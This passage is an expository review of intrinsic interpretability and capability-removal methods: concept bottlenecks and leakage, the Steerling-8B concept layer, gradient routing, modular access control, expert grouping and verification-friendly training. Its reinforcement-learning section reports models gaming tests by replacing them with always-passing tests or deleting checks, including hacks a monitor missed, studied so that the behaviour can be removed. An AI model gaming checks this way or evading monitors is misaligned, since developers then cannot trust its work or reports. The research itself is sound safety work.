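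The researchers also gave the modules representations of single words without their context. A transformer's usual representation of "dogs" can contain information from other words in the sentence, such as "black", which makes it easier for the "find" module to do the filtering too.

Subramanian and colleagues report that supervision and better module designs made the modules much more faithful, with minimal loss of accuracy. Their measures show whether a module's output is correct, but not whether later modules use it as intended. An interchange intervention could test this by replacing the output of "find" with its output for another picture and checking whether the count changes to match.

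## Sending a language model's predictions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has a layer whose values stand for named concepts, unlike a neural module network, where the names belong to steps of the computation. In the design that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, one network scores each input on a list of concepts, such as "grey wings" or "forked tail" for a photograph of a bird. A second, usually simple, predictor uses only these scores to predict the species. Training uses correct labels for the concepts, so the scores are less likely to take on the wrong meaning than if training relied on logical rules alone. But a score can still carry information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call leakage.

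### How leakage works

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) sets out Koh and colleagues' three ways to train the concept network and the predictor. In independent training, the predictor learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, the concept network learns first, and the predictor then learns from its scores. In joint training, both learn at once. Leakage occurs when the predictor learns from soft scores, such as 0.8, instead of a plain yes or no.

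Suppose a model must tell gulls from terns, and its only concept is "grey wings", which is true of every bird in the data, so the concept's true labels contain no information about the species. Joint training could still reach perfect accuracy by scoring gulls at 0.95 and terns at 0.75, with a predictor that answers "gull" above 0.85. Someone checking the concept would count both scores as a yes and find no errors. But if a user corrected a tern's score from 0.75 to 1, because its wings are grey, the model would change its answer from "tern", which was right, to "gull".

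Independent training would prevent this, since a predictor trained only on ones and zeros can't learn a threshold at 0.85. But with only this concept as input, the predictor could do no better than guessing.

Researchers detect leakage by comparing the predicted concepts with the true ones. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines two measures. Concepts-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the answer, compared with its true value. Interconcept leakage is the extra information it carries about other concepts. If gulls and terns are equally common, the predicted score in the example carries one bit of information about the species, while the true label carries none. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a simpler method, training one classifier on the predicted concepts and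 another on the true ones. The predicted concepts leak if the first classifier does better.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.098 for a model that represents each concept as a list of numbers instead of one score. A third design scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. These results come from one seed, and leakage estimates also depend on how they are computed. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested its measure mainly on artificial data and found that the measure's stability varied with the classifier used to compute it.

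Leakage often makes up for a list of concepts that is too short. Some models therefore include a side channel that gives the predictor information about the input beyond the named concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such channels as a direct route for leakage, but notes that removing them can make predictions much worse. Short lists are an extreme problem for language models, because no list of concepts covers everything that affects the next word.

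### Labelling the training text

In February 2026, Guide Labs released an eight-billion-parameter language model with a concept layer. In its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company calls it the first interpretable model that can trace any token to its input, to concepts people can understand and to its training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues explain how the company built it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

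Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model trained to restore random tokens that have been replaced with a mask. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 masks and fills in the tokens it is most confident about first.

The concept layer needed labels for more than a trillion tokens, so the team automated the work:

1. They split 6.6 million sample documents into 44 million short chunks. A language model tagged each chunk, producing about 14 million different tags.
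2. They grouped the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. The language model named the rest, and the team merged near-duplicates.
3. They trained a smaller model to label any chunk with the resulting concepts, then ran it on the whole training text, about 11 billion chunks.

The final list has 33,732 entries. Nearly all describe subject matter, but about 80 describe tone, 38 refer to demographic groups and 8 relate to alignment.

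The labels are rough. A language model judged how well the smaller model's labels fitted new chunks, and the average rating was 2.94 out of 5. A rating of 3 means the concept is moderately present, and 2 means the connection is weak or tangential. The team counted a 2 as a success. The judge had also written the original tags and concept names. On small samples from the first two steps, people's ratings were about 0.4 points higher than the judge's.

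A separate human study tested whether the concepts' names make sense to people. For each concept, the team listed the words that are unusually common in chunks with that label, using:

lift = frequency of the word in the concept's chunks ÷ frequency of the word in all chunks

Nine people saw only these words for 100 concepts. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, were borderline in 27% and were incoherent in 17%. In a second round, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people in the first round averaged 3.50. Names taken from similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

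The automatic names are therefore about as good as human ones when a word list has a clear theme. But the study tested the names against the labelled text, not the trained model, so it doesn't show that Steerling's "football" score is high only when the text is about football.

### Splitting one token's score

An ordinary transformer ends with a list of numbers, h, from which it computes a score for every possible token. Steerling's concept layer splits h into three parts first:

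h = named part + unnamed part + remainder

Each named concept has an activation between 0 and 1 and a learned vector. The named part is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its activation. The unnamed part works the same way, but its concepts have no labels. It has about 101,000 concepts, three times as many as the named part, and their vectors are all mixtures of the same 256 directions. The final version of the model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at a time. The remainder is whatever the two sums leave out.

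The last step is linear, so each part adds a definite amount to a token's score. For a concept, this amount is its activation times the match between its vector and the token's. With invented numbers, the score for the token "goal" might be:

| Source | Activation | Match with "goal" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concept: football | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Named concept: politics | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
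| An unnamed concept | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Remainder | – | – | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 3.9 |

If an engineer removes only "football" from this sum, the score falls to exactly 1.2. This exactness is an advantage over post-hoc tools, which usually approximate a model's activations.

### The losses that train the concepts

The training loss has four terms:

total loss = token loss + λ₁ × concept loss + λ₂ × reconstruction loss + λ₃ × independence loss

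The concept loss compares the named activations with the labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so the method first computes the probability that the concept appears at at least one of the chunk's masked tokens. If "football" has activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 at a chunk's three masked tokens, this probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64. Training raises it if the chunk has the label and lowers it otherwise.

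The reconstruction loss shrinks the remainder by training the unnamed part to match what is left of h after subtracting the correctly labelled concepts. The independence loss penalises linear correlation between the named and unnamed parts, so that the unnamed part doesn't just repeat the named one.

The token loss can cause leakage by training the named activations to carry whatever helps predict the text. To limit this, the team replaced the model's activations with the labels all the time at first, half the time later in the main training run, and not at all by the end of a shorter second stage. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a concept named "sports" could also hold hidden information about gender. The split would still correctly predict the effect of changing that concept, but the name wouldn't fully describe what the concept contains.

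### What the exact split leaves out

The three parts always add up to exactly h because the remainder is defined as whatever the other two leave out. This holds even if the concept vectors are random or have the wrong names. The concepts matter only to the extent that training makes the model depend on them. To encourage that dependence, the team applied dropout to the remainder, at a rate of 10% in the main run and 30% in the second stage. They also tried removing the remainder, but the model became so much worse that they kept the remainder in.

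The split also covers only the last step. It can show that "football" raised the score of "goal", but not why "football" was active. Ordinary dense transformer layers compute that activation, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* goes further, describing the layer as one that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The design contradicts this, because predictions can also use the unnamed part and the remainder. The company's measure of concept use does not settle how much they do:

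concept contribution = (|named| + |unnamed|) ÷ (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

In the example, the named concepts add 2.5 in total, the unnamed one adds 1.0 and the remainder adds 0.4, so the score is 3.5 ÷ 3.9 = 0.90. The score would be the same if the named concepts added 0.1 and the unnamed one added 3.4. Steerling scored 0.876 after the second stage, so about an eighth of the total came from the remainder. The rest could have come mostly from named concepts or mostly from unnamed ones.

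Researchers can try to name the unnamed concepts afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports concepts for British spelling, "you" in six languages and broken text encoding. These are useful, but naming them is post-hoc interpretation, which the concept layer was supposed to make unnecessary.

The team measured three other properties, and followed all four through a final stage of training on instructions:

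| Measure | Main training | Second stage | Instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dependence between named and unnamed parts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between a concept's name and the tokens it promotes, out of 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The low concept loss, as rounded, is weak evidence that Steerling detects concepts well, because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, almost all of which are absent from any given chunk. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk in its evaluation. A predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002. None of the four measures directly tests for leakage into the named concepts.

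### Whether the cost grows with scale

To find out what the concept layer costs, the team trained diffusion models and ordinary left-to-right models, with and without it. For each kind, they used four computing budgets and trained four to six sizes of model at each budget. They then fitted a curve to the best loss at each budget:

best loss = a × compute^α

A more negative α means the loss falls faster as compute increases. Adding the concept layer changed α from −0.060 to −0.070 for left-to-right models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models. In the diffusion models, ten times as much compute lowered the loss by about 11% without the layer and 15% with it.

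The gap in loss isn't fixed, because the change is in the exponent, though Madsen and colleagues call this a small, fixed offset and not a growing penalty. Over the range they tested, the gap narrowed. They attribute this partly to the smallest models, where the concept list takes up most of the parameters. The layer accounts for about 89% of a model built around a 10-million-parameter transformer, but only 4% of Steerling. The experiments are good evidence against a rapidly growing penalty, but they don't show how large the penalty is at eight billion parameters. A more flexible curve, fitted only to the small models, predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, but the actual loss was 2.72.

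All four interpretability measures improved with compute in the small models, but the predictions for Steerling had mixed accuracy. Concept contribution was 0.876, slightly below the predicted 0.915. Dependence between the named and unnamed parts was 1.55, which the team highlights as better than the 2.16 predicted from compute alone. But their other curve, which treats model size and amount of text separately and fitted the small models better, predicted 0.62. By that standard, the two parts overlapped much more than expected.

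The team also compared Steerling with other developers' models of similar size, which the team says used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average benchmark scores in percent.

| Model | Before instruction training (seven benchmarks) | After (six benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4 | – |
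| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling scored about 11% below the other models' average, which roughly supports the claim that it comes within 10%. It scored 10 points lower than LLaDA, the other diffusion model. After instruction training, it scored 26% below the average of the models tested. Some of these gaps may be due to Steerling's smaller training budget or its data, which initially contained little mathematics or code. Measuring how much the concept layer reduces performance would require training a second eight-billion-parameter model on the same text without the layer.

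### Steering with a concept's vector

Steering means changing the model's output by strengthening or weakening a concept while it writes. To strengthen one, the method adds the concept's vector to the model's internal state at every masked position, from a chosen layer onwards:

new state = old state + strength × concept vector

Researchers already steer ordinary models this way, but they have to estimate the vector after training. Steerling has a learned vector for each named concept.

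The team tested 72 random concepts. A language model scored each text from 0 to 2 on how strongly the concept appeared and on how well the text was written. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, so it is low if either average is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
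| Steering after main training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after the second stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The first three rows are for the model after main training. Steering produced the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the writing was much worse. About a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strongly the team steered. Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to the fact that the model was not trained with added vectors. Learning a vector for each concept was evidently not enough for reliable control.

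They therefore added steering to the second stage, using text with separate concept labels for each token. One extra loss trained the model to activate the added concept, and another trained it to give high probability to words typical of that concept. In a shorter trial run, this training raised the quality score from 0.99 to 1.14 but the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24, with little effect on other benchmarks. Even after the full second stage, steering scored no higher overall than prompting had before that stage.

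When the team weakened the concept "academic and commercial publishing" by subtracting its vector, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because their vectors pointed away from it. The method now lowers only the scores of words that match the concept.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes that engineers fix harmful outputs by identifying the concepts behind them and suppressing those concepts. In its example, a prompt led the model to give instructions for explosive devices. But information about explosives may also pass through the unnamed part or the remainder, so a convincing test would include many prompts written to get around the suppression.

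### Outside checks and other designs

Guide Labs devised the interpretability measures and reported the results itself. A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training concepts to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts don't cause its decisions. This objection is based on the model's design rather than an experiment. The concepts contribute to the final scores, but an earlier layer may already have determined the answer.

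Guide Labs says the release includes the software to run the model but not the code to train it. So outsiders could remove the named part, the unnamed part and the remainder, one at a time, and measure how much each matters. It would be harder for them to retrain the model with a different random seed and check whether the concepts behave the same way.

The claim about tracing outputs to training data also needs qualification. The system converts the model's internal state into the format of a separate text-comparison model, then retrieves the most similar training chunks. Madsen and colleagues state that this measures similarity, not influence, so a retrieved chunk may have had no effect on the output.

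Sun and colleagues introduced CB-LLM in 2025, and Gao and colleagues describe it in their survey of intrinsic methods. Like Steerling, it has a side channel, but it uses adversarial training to remove information about the named concepts from that channel. This could remove nonlinear overlap that Steerling's independence loss does not penalize. However, CB-LLM's concept lists are much smaller and cover narrow tasks, such as sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. PRISM, from 2026, builds each prediction from a few learned prototypes instead of named concepts. Each prototype is tied to a group of similar training examples, so a user has to work out what the examples have in common.

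## Confining a capability to parameters that can be removed

Suppressing a named concept in a model such as Steerling-8B can leave the same information in other parts of the model. Gradient routing instead masks gradients during training to confine what the model learns from labelled examples, such as virology texts, to a part that engineers can later delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gradient Routing* that controlling a few safety-critical properties this way might be enough, even if no one understands the whole network.

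Engineers only need to know which examples trained the removable parameters, not how to interpret them. Those examples also give the parameters a definite function, unlike the groups of neurons produced by a penalty on connections.

### One example through the mask

Suppose a tiny network has one input, x, and two hidden neurons. One neuron, g, is for general use and the other, r, is removable. The output is y:

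g = a₁x
r = a₂x
y = b₁g + b₂r

Let x = 2, a₁ = 0.5, a₂ = 0.25, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 2. The mask has no effect on the forward pass, so g = 1, r = 0.5 and y = 1 + 1 = 2. If the right answer is 3 and the loss is half the squared error, the backward pass gives these gradients for a labelled example:

| Weight | Ordinary training | Gradient routing | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, into the general neuron | −2 | 0 | 0 |
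| b₁, out of the general neuron | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| a₂, into the removable neuron | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| b₂, out of the removable neuron | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Cloud and colleagues apply the mask to activations. The backward pass stops at g, so a₁ doesn't change. But b₁ still changes, because its gradient depends on the value of g and not on a backward pass through g. With a step size of 0.05, b₁ rises to 1.05. If r is then deleted, the network outputs 1.05 for this input instead of the 1.00 it would have output before the step, so a little of what it learned from the labelled example has stayed in the general part.

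Selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Data Filtering*, prevents this. It computes every gradient as usual, then sets the gradients of the general weights to zero. In the example, the output after deletion is still exactly 1.00. The method also disrupts training less than stopping the backward pass at g, which would withhold half of the correction from any earlier layer, including that layer's removable neurons.

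Shilov and colleagues add a rule that switches off the removable weights during the forward pass on a sample of texts labelled as harmless, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. They treat all other texts as unlabelled and use them to train the whole network.

### Why unlabelled examples may settle there too

If engineers could label every virology text, they could leave those texts out of training, which is called data filtering. Gradient routing is most useful when some labels are missing, but it then depends on the removable parameters learning most of the virology in the unlabelled texts.

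The tiny network shows how this could happen. After one step of gradient routing, its output for x = 2 is 2.87, so the error has fallen from 1 to 0.13. An unlabelled example of the same kind now produces much smaller gradients everywhere, including in the general weights. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Labelled examples create useful features in the removable part. Those features also help with related unlabelled examples, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct. Absorption is only a tendency, since the unlabelled example still changes a₁ and b₁ slightly.

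Their early experiments gave some evidence of absorption. In a language model with 303 million parameters, they routed only the token "California" to one number in the residual stream. Tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that number, and raising it made the model write about California. They also tried to remove a smaller model's ability to handle stories that mentioned trees or forests. When some of these stories were unlabeled, routing removed more of this ability than data filtering did, but the model became worse at other stories.

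They also routed 20 virology-related tokens, including "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting these neurons at first damaged the model generally, raising the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text. The researchers then trained the model briefly on ordinary text, and afterwards on two virology examples to test whether the knowledge would return. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text, but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

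### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. They labeled the articles with Wikipedia's topic classifier, and biology articles made up 3.7% of the text.

They compared the result with two kinds of data filtering. The weak filter left out only the biology articles. The strict filter also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which often contain some biology. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the unfiltered one, so they saw more text on the remaining subjects.

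The forget loss is the loss on biology articles, which should be high after deletion. The retain loss is the loss on other subjects, which should stay low. Because losses are hard to interpret, the table gives the researchers' estimates of how much less computation, in percent, an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss.

| Method | Biology (higher is better) | Related subjects (lower is better) | General knowledge (lower is better) |
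|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |

Masking gave the highest forget loss. Its retain loss on related subjects was between those of the two filters, so it kept some medicine and chemistry that the strict filter removed. On general knowledge, its retain loss was slightly higher than the unfiltered model's, and both filters' losses were lower. The paper gives the decline in general knowledge as 5% in some places and 6% in others.

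A model can have a high forget loss because it is worse at everything, so the researchers also compared the methods at equal retain loss. Masking still had the highest forget loss. Its errors were spread over many biology tokens and didn't come from a few extreme failures.

However, even before the deletion, the model's biology loss was only as good as that of an unfiltered model trained with 85% less computation. The small removable part had evidently not learned much biology, so deletion explains only part of the 99%. This matters because Shilov and colleagues suggest that developers could give the full model to trusted users, such as medical researchers, and the reduced one to everyone else. A version with more removable neurons and looser masking was better suited to this use. Its biology penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after it.

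### When labels are missing

Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. They controlled the labelling errors exactly by leaving a chosen share of the Spanish stories unlabelled. With perfect labels, filtering removed Spanish as effectively as masking did and harmed the model's English less. When even 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, masking gave a better trade-off between removing Spanish and preserving English. However, the masked model's final loss on English was only about as low as the filtered model's had been 80% of the way through training.

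The researchers also measured how much Spanish the general weights had learned:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in training

In one run, 20% of the Spanish training data (144 million tokens) was unlabelled. After the removable parameters were deleted, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.7% (965,000 out of 144 million). A model trained on filtered data has a leakage of 100% by definition, because it learns normally from every example the filter misses.

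Leakage also fell as model size rose from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, because a filter that misses a fixed number of dangerous texts may be less useful for larger models, which learn more from each text. But the leakage figures may be too low, because deletion can make some tokens extremely improbable, which raises the loss even if the knowledge remains. The researchers corrected for this in their main results but not in their leakage measurements. Spanish is also easier to separate from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology, because much Spanish vocabulary doesn't appear in the English stories.

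Direct evidence of absorption comes from measuring which weights would change most on examples with no mask. The removable weights' gradients, relative to the size of the weights, were much larger on Spanish text than on English text. The general weights' gradients were almost equal for both languages, so the evidence that the removable weights specialised in Spanish is stronger than the evidence that the general weights didn't learn it.

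### How quickly the knowledge returns

A high forget loss can mean that a model has lost knowledge or only that it no longer expresses it. Relearning tests try to distinguish these cases by training the model on the removed subject and measuring how quickly its performance recovers. If the knowledge is still in the weights, a little training should bring it back.

Shilov and colleagues trained each Wikipedia model on equal amounts of biology and other text until its biology loss matched the unfiltered model's. They included a model treated with RMU, which corrupts a trained model's internal representations of the unwanted subject.

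| Method | Training steps to recover | Biology tokens seen |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training text contained about 137 million biology tokens from Wikipedia. Recovering the knowledge took about two thirds as much biology text after masking, and about a tenth as much after RMU.

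Some of the delay could reflect the masked model's slightly worse general performance. It took about as long to recover as a weakly filtered model with equal general knowledge, so masking didn't clearly beat filtering in this test. The masked model's biology loss also fell faster at first, which suggests that deletion had suppressed some of its knowledge rather than removed it.

These tests measure how much training it takes to recover the removed capability. They matter most for models whose weights are public, because a user who can only send prompts to a company's server can't run this kind of training unless the company offers it as a service.

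### Several modules in larger models

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several capabilities and to models of up to 5 billion parameters. They added four small modules beside the main MLP in every layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. During training, each module is active only for its own subject and for some general text. Afterwards, an operator can switch on any combination of modules, so one training run provides 16 versions of the model. Data filtering would need a separate run for each version.

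In an 800-million-parameter model, switching modules off gave almost the same results as filtering. The researchers also got almost the same results with a simpler method. They trained a model on general text, froze it, and then trained a small add-on called a LoRA adapter for each subject. Gradient routing therefore isn't needed to make capabilities removable when every text has the right label. However, its modules worked better in combination than the adapters, which interfered with one another.

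Routing had a larger advantage when half the texts had no label. Each model's score was the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. On subjects the model was supposed to lack, routing scored 0.60, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. Even perfect removal wouldn't bring this score to zero, because a model learns grammar and common vocabulary from general text, and these also help it predict virology papers.

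Roland and colleagues didn't fully isolate the shared parameters. In the 800-million-parameter model, these parameters also learned from half of the batches of text on the four subjects. Each subject's module was active during those batches, so absorption may explain why so little of the capability remained after the module was switched off. The researchers haven't tested this explanation directly.

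The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and routing gave results close to those of filtering at each size. The gap between retained and removed subjects widened as the models grew. But the 2- and 5-billion-parameter results come from single runs, and the 5-billion-parameter model did unexpectedly well on the subject it was meant to keep, which they attribute to how their settings interact with model size.

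Removed subjects were also harder to relearn in larger models. Some of this trend is to be expected, because the test always used about half a million tokens, which is a smaller fraction of the training text for larger models. The Wikipedia test used far more, 92 million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with more data or computation could partly restore the capability.

### Removing behaviour learned from rewards

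Cloud and colleagues also tried routing in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions. They wanted an agent on a 5×5 grid to move to a diamond and avoid a ghost, but the reward differed between the two only on supervised squares. Ordinary training produced an agent that avoided ghosts on supervised squares and went to those on unsupervised squares. Routing the two behaviours to separate modules and then using only the diamond module worked better even when just 1% of squares were supervised.

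Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied this idea to reward hacking in language models, where a model earns a high reward in a way its developers didn't intend. They froze an 8-billion-parameter model and added two sets of neurons, one to keep and one to delete. A monitor checked each answer for hacks. If it detected one, only the removable neurons learned from that answer; otherwise, both sets did. They also trained the model on separate coding problems with the removable neurons switched off.

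The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing a short program and returning it with a test. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, which the monitor detected, or by deleting the check that each number was used once, which the monitor missed. When the researchers penalised detected hacks, the model stopped replacing the test but deleted the check in about 26% of its answers. With routing, up to 38% of answers contained detectable hacks before the researchers deleted the added neurons, and almost none contained any hack afterwards. When they added and deleted the same neurons without routing, about 22% of answers still contained hacks.

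This is good evidence that deletion removed the detected behaviour. But the hacks that the monitor missed never became common during routed training, probably because the model was already earning rewards from the detectable ones, so the experiment doesn't show that deletion removes undetected hacks. Six simpler tasks with a 135-million-parameter model give better evidence, because undetected hacks did appear in some of these tasks and deletion made those hacks much less frequent. In these tasks, the version without the removable neurons also received some training with a penalty for detected hacks.

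Ward and colleagues found only weak evidence of absorption. In their exploratory tests, gradients didn't separate between the two sets of neurons as clearly as in Shilov and colleagues' Spanish experiment. Deletion also sometimes reduced useful ability, because both sets of neurons learn from answers that the monitor doesn't flag.

In their largest experiment, Ward and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding sessions. When a prompt told the finished model to cheat, it never did so on 99 test tasks. The original model cheated on about 30%, as did a model trained on sessions with all the cheating filtered out. Routing therefore not only kept the model from learning to cheat but also made it ignore an explicit instruction, which Ward and colleagues note may not be desirable. Each method was run only once. Without the prompt, most methods produced little cheating, so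 the experiment provides less evidence about normal use.

### Experts that work without the rest

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. Each MLP layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In ordinary models, experts tend to respond to features such as punctuation or prepositions, so even a text on one subject uses most of the experts.

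In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a model whose experts form groups by subject, without using subject labels. The tokens in one document are usually about the same thing, so EMO averages the router's probabilities over the whole document and keeps the experts with the highest averages. The router then selects each token's experts from this shared pool.

Suppose there are four experts, the pool holds two, and each token uses one:

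| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second token | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.325 | 0.075 | 0.30 |

Expert 2 has the highest average, and experts 1 and 4 tie for the other place. If the tie goes to expert 1, the second token must use expert 2 instead of expert 4, its first choice. Over many documents, this pushes texts on similar subjects towards the same experts. The pool's size varies at random between documents, so that groups of different sizes learn to work alone.

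EMO has 14 billion parameters and 128 experts in each MLP layer, and uses about 1 billion parameters per token. To test a subject such as physics, Wang and colleagues kept the experts that the router used most on a few physics examples and removed the others. Keeping a quarter of the experts lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on average, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about three. In a standard model with the same design and training text, accuracy fell by about 10 and 15 points.

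With all its experts, EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than the standard model on four of five groups of tests and slightly higher on the fifth. The researchers describe the two models as matching.

These results show that a few experts are enough for a subject, but not that the other experts lack it. If 32 experts can answer physics questions, some of the remaining 96 might be able to as well. To show that the capability is absent from the rest, researchers would have to remove the physics experts, test the remaining model on physics, and then try to retrain the capability. EMO's training doesn't keep a subject out of the other experts, since the pool for a document can include nearly all the experts. One expert and all the attention layers also learn from every document.

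Wang and colleagues demonstrate that EMO can save memory. They propose using it to control which subjects a model covers only as a future direction, for example by switching off experts for gambling or adult content in an app for children. The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near-full performance with just 12.5 percent* describes this control as something EMO allows.

### What deletion leaves behind

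Deleting a module removes what its weights store, but the shared parameters keep everything they learned from other text. Dangerous and useful capabilities often depend on the same knowledge. Deleting a virology module can leave general biology knowledge in place, and deleting a cybersecurity module can leave the ability to write code. Engineers can route more related material to the removable part, but deleting that part then removes more of the model's useful knowledge.

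The experiments on removing knowledge measured how well models predict text, not whether they could help someone carry out a dangerous task. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for meaningful tests of dangerous capabilities. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training, such as training a model to follow instructions, would preserve the separation between modules.

A user may also be able to supply the missing facts. A model with no stored knowledge of a virus can still read a paper about it in the prompt and reason about what it says, because the general skills of reading and reasoning are in the shared parameters. Shilov and colleagues cite earlier work that found this weakness in models trained on filtered data. They expect masking to have the same weakness, although they didn't test this, so they recommend using deletion alongside other safeguards.

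## Training networks so that properties can be proved

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a stated set, whereas tests of a model with a deleted module cover only the prompts and training runs that researchers try. Some training methods structure a network in ways that make these proofs faster. A program called a verifier produces the proofs, and it doesn't need named concepts or modules with recognisable jobs.

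### What a verifier proves

Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which can give a wrong answer after a change that people would barely notice. Attack programs search for such changes, but an attack that finds none doesn't show that none exist. A verifier can settle the question for one image, x, and a limit, ε (epsilon), on how much each pixel may change:

for every image x′ within ε of x at each pixel: score of the correct class − score of any other class > 0

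For each test image, the verifier either proves the property, finds an altered image that violates it, or runs out of time. Proved accuracy is the share of test images for which it finds a proof within the time limit. A proof for one photograph of a cat doesn't cover other photographs of cats.

Nonlinear units make a network hard to verify. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, x), so it passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Either case alone is linear and easy to analyse. But if small changes to the image can give the unit an input of either sign, the verifier may have to consider both cases. Ten such units have up to 1,024 combinations, and n units have up to 2ⁿ. Verifiers can often rule out many combinations at once, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

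A verifier finds the units whose input can't change sign by computing a lower and an upper bound on each unit's input. Interval arithmetic computes these bounds quickly, one layer at a time. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and two units receive x + 2 and 2 − x. The first input lies between 2 and 3 and the second between 1 and 2, so both units are always on. Interval arithmetic treats their outputs as independent, so it bounds the sum between 3 and 5, although the sum is always 4. Proofs remain valid when the bounds are too wide, but the verifier may fail to prove a property that holds.

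### Training for stable units

In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) trained networks to be both robust and easy to verify. They call a unit stable on an image if no allowed change to the image can switch the unit on or off. They began with adversarial training, which uses images altered by an attack, and added four measures one at a time. The table gives results for MNIST handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1.

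| Training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Proved accuracy (%) | Unstable units per image | Solving time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17 | 19.00 | 1,518 | 2,970 |
| + L1 penalty on weights | 99.00 | 82.17 | 505 | 22.0 |
| + weights below 0.001 set to zero | 98.99 | 89.13 | 503 | 11.7 |
| + ReLUs that rarely switch removed | 98.94 | 91.58 | 278 | 6.4 |
| + stability loss | 98.68 | 94.33 | 101 | 0.5 |

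The verifier had a time limit of an hour per image for the first network and two minutes per image for the others. For the first network, it ran on only 100 images.

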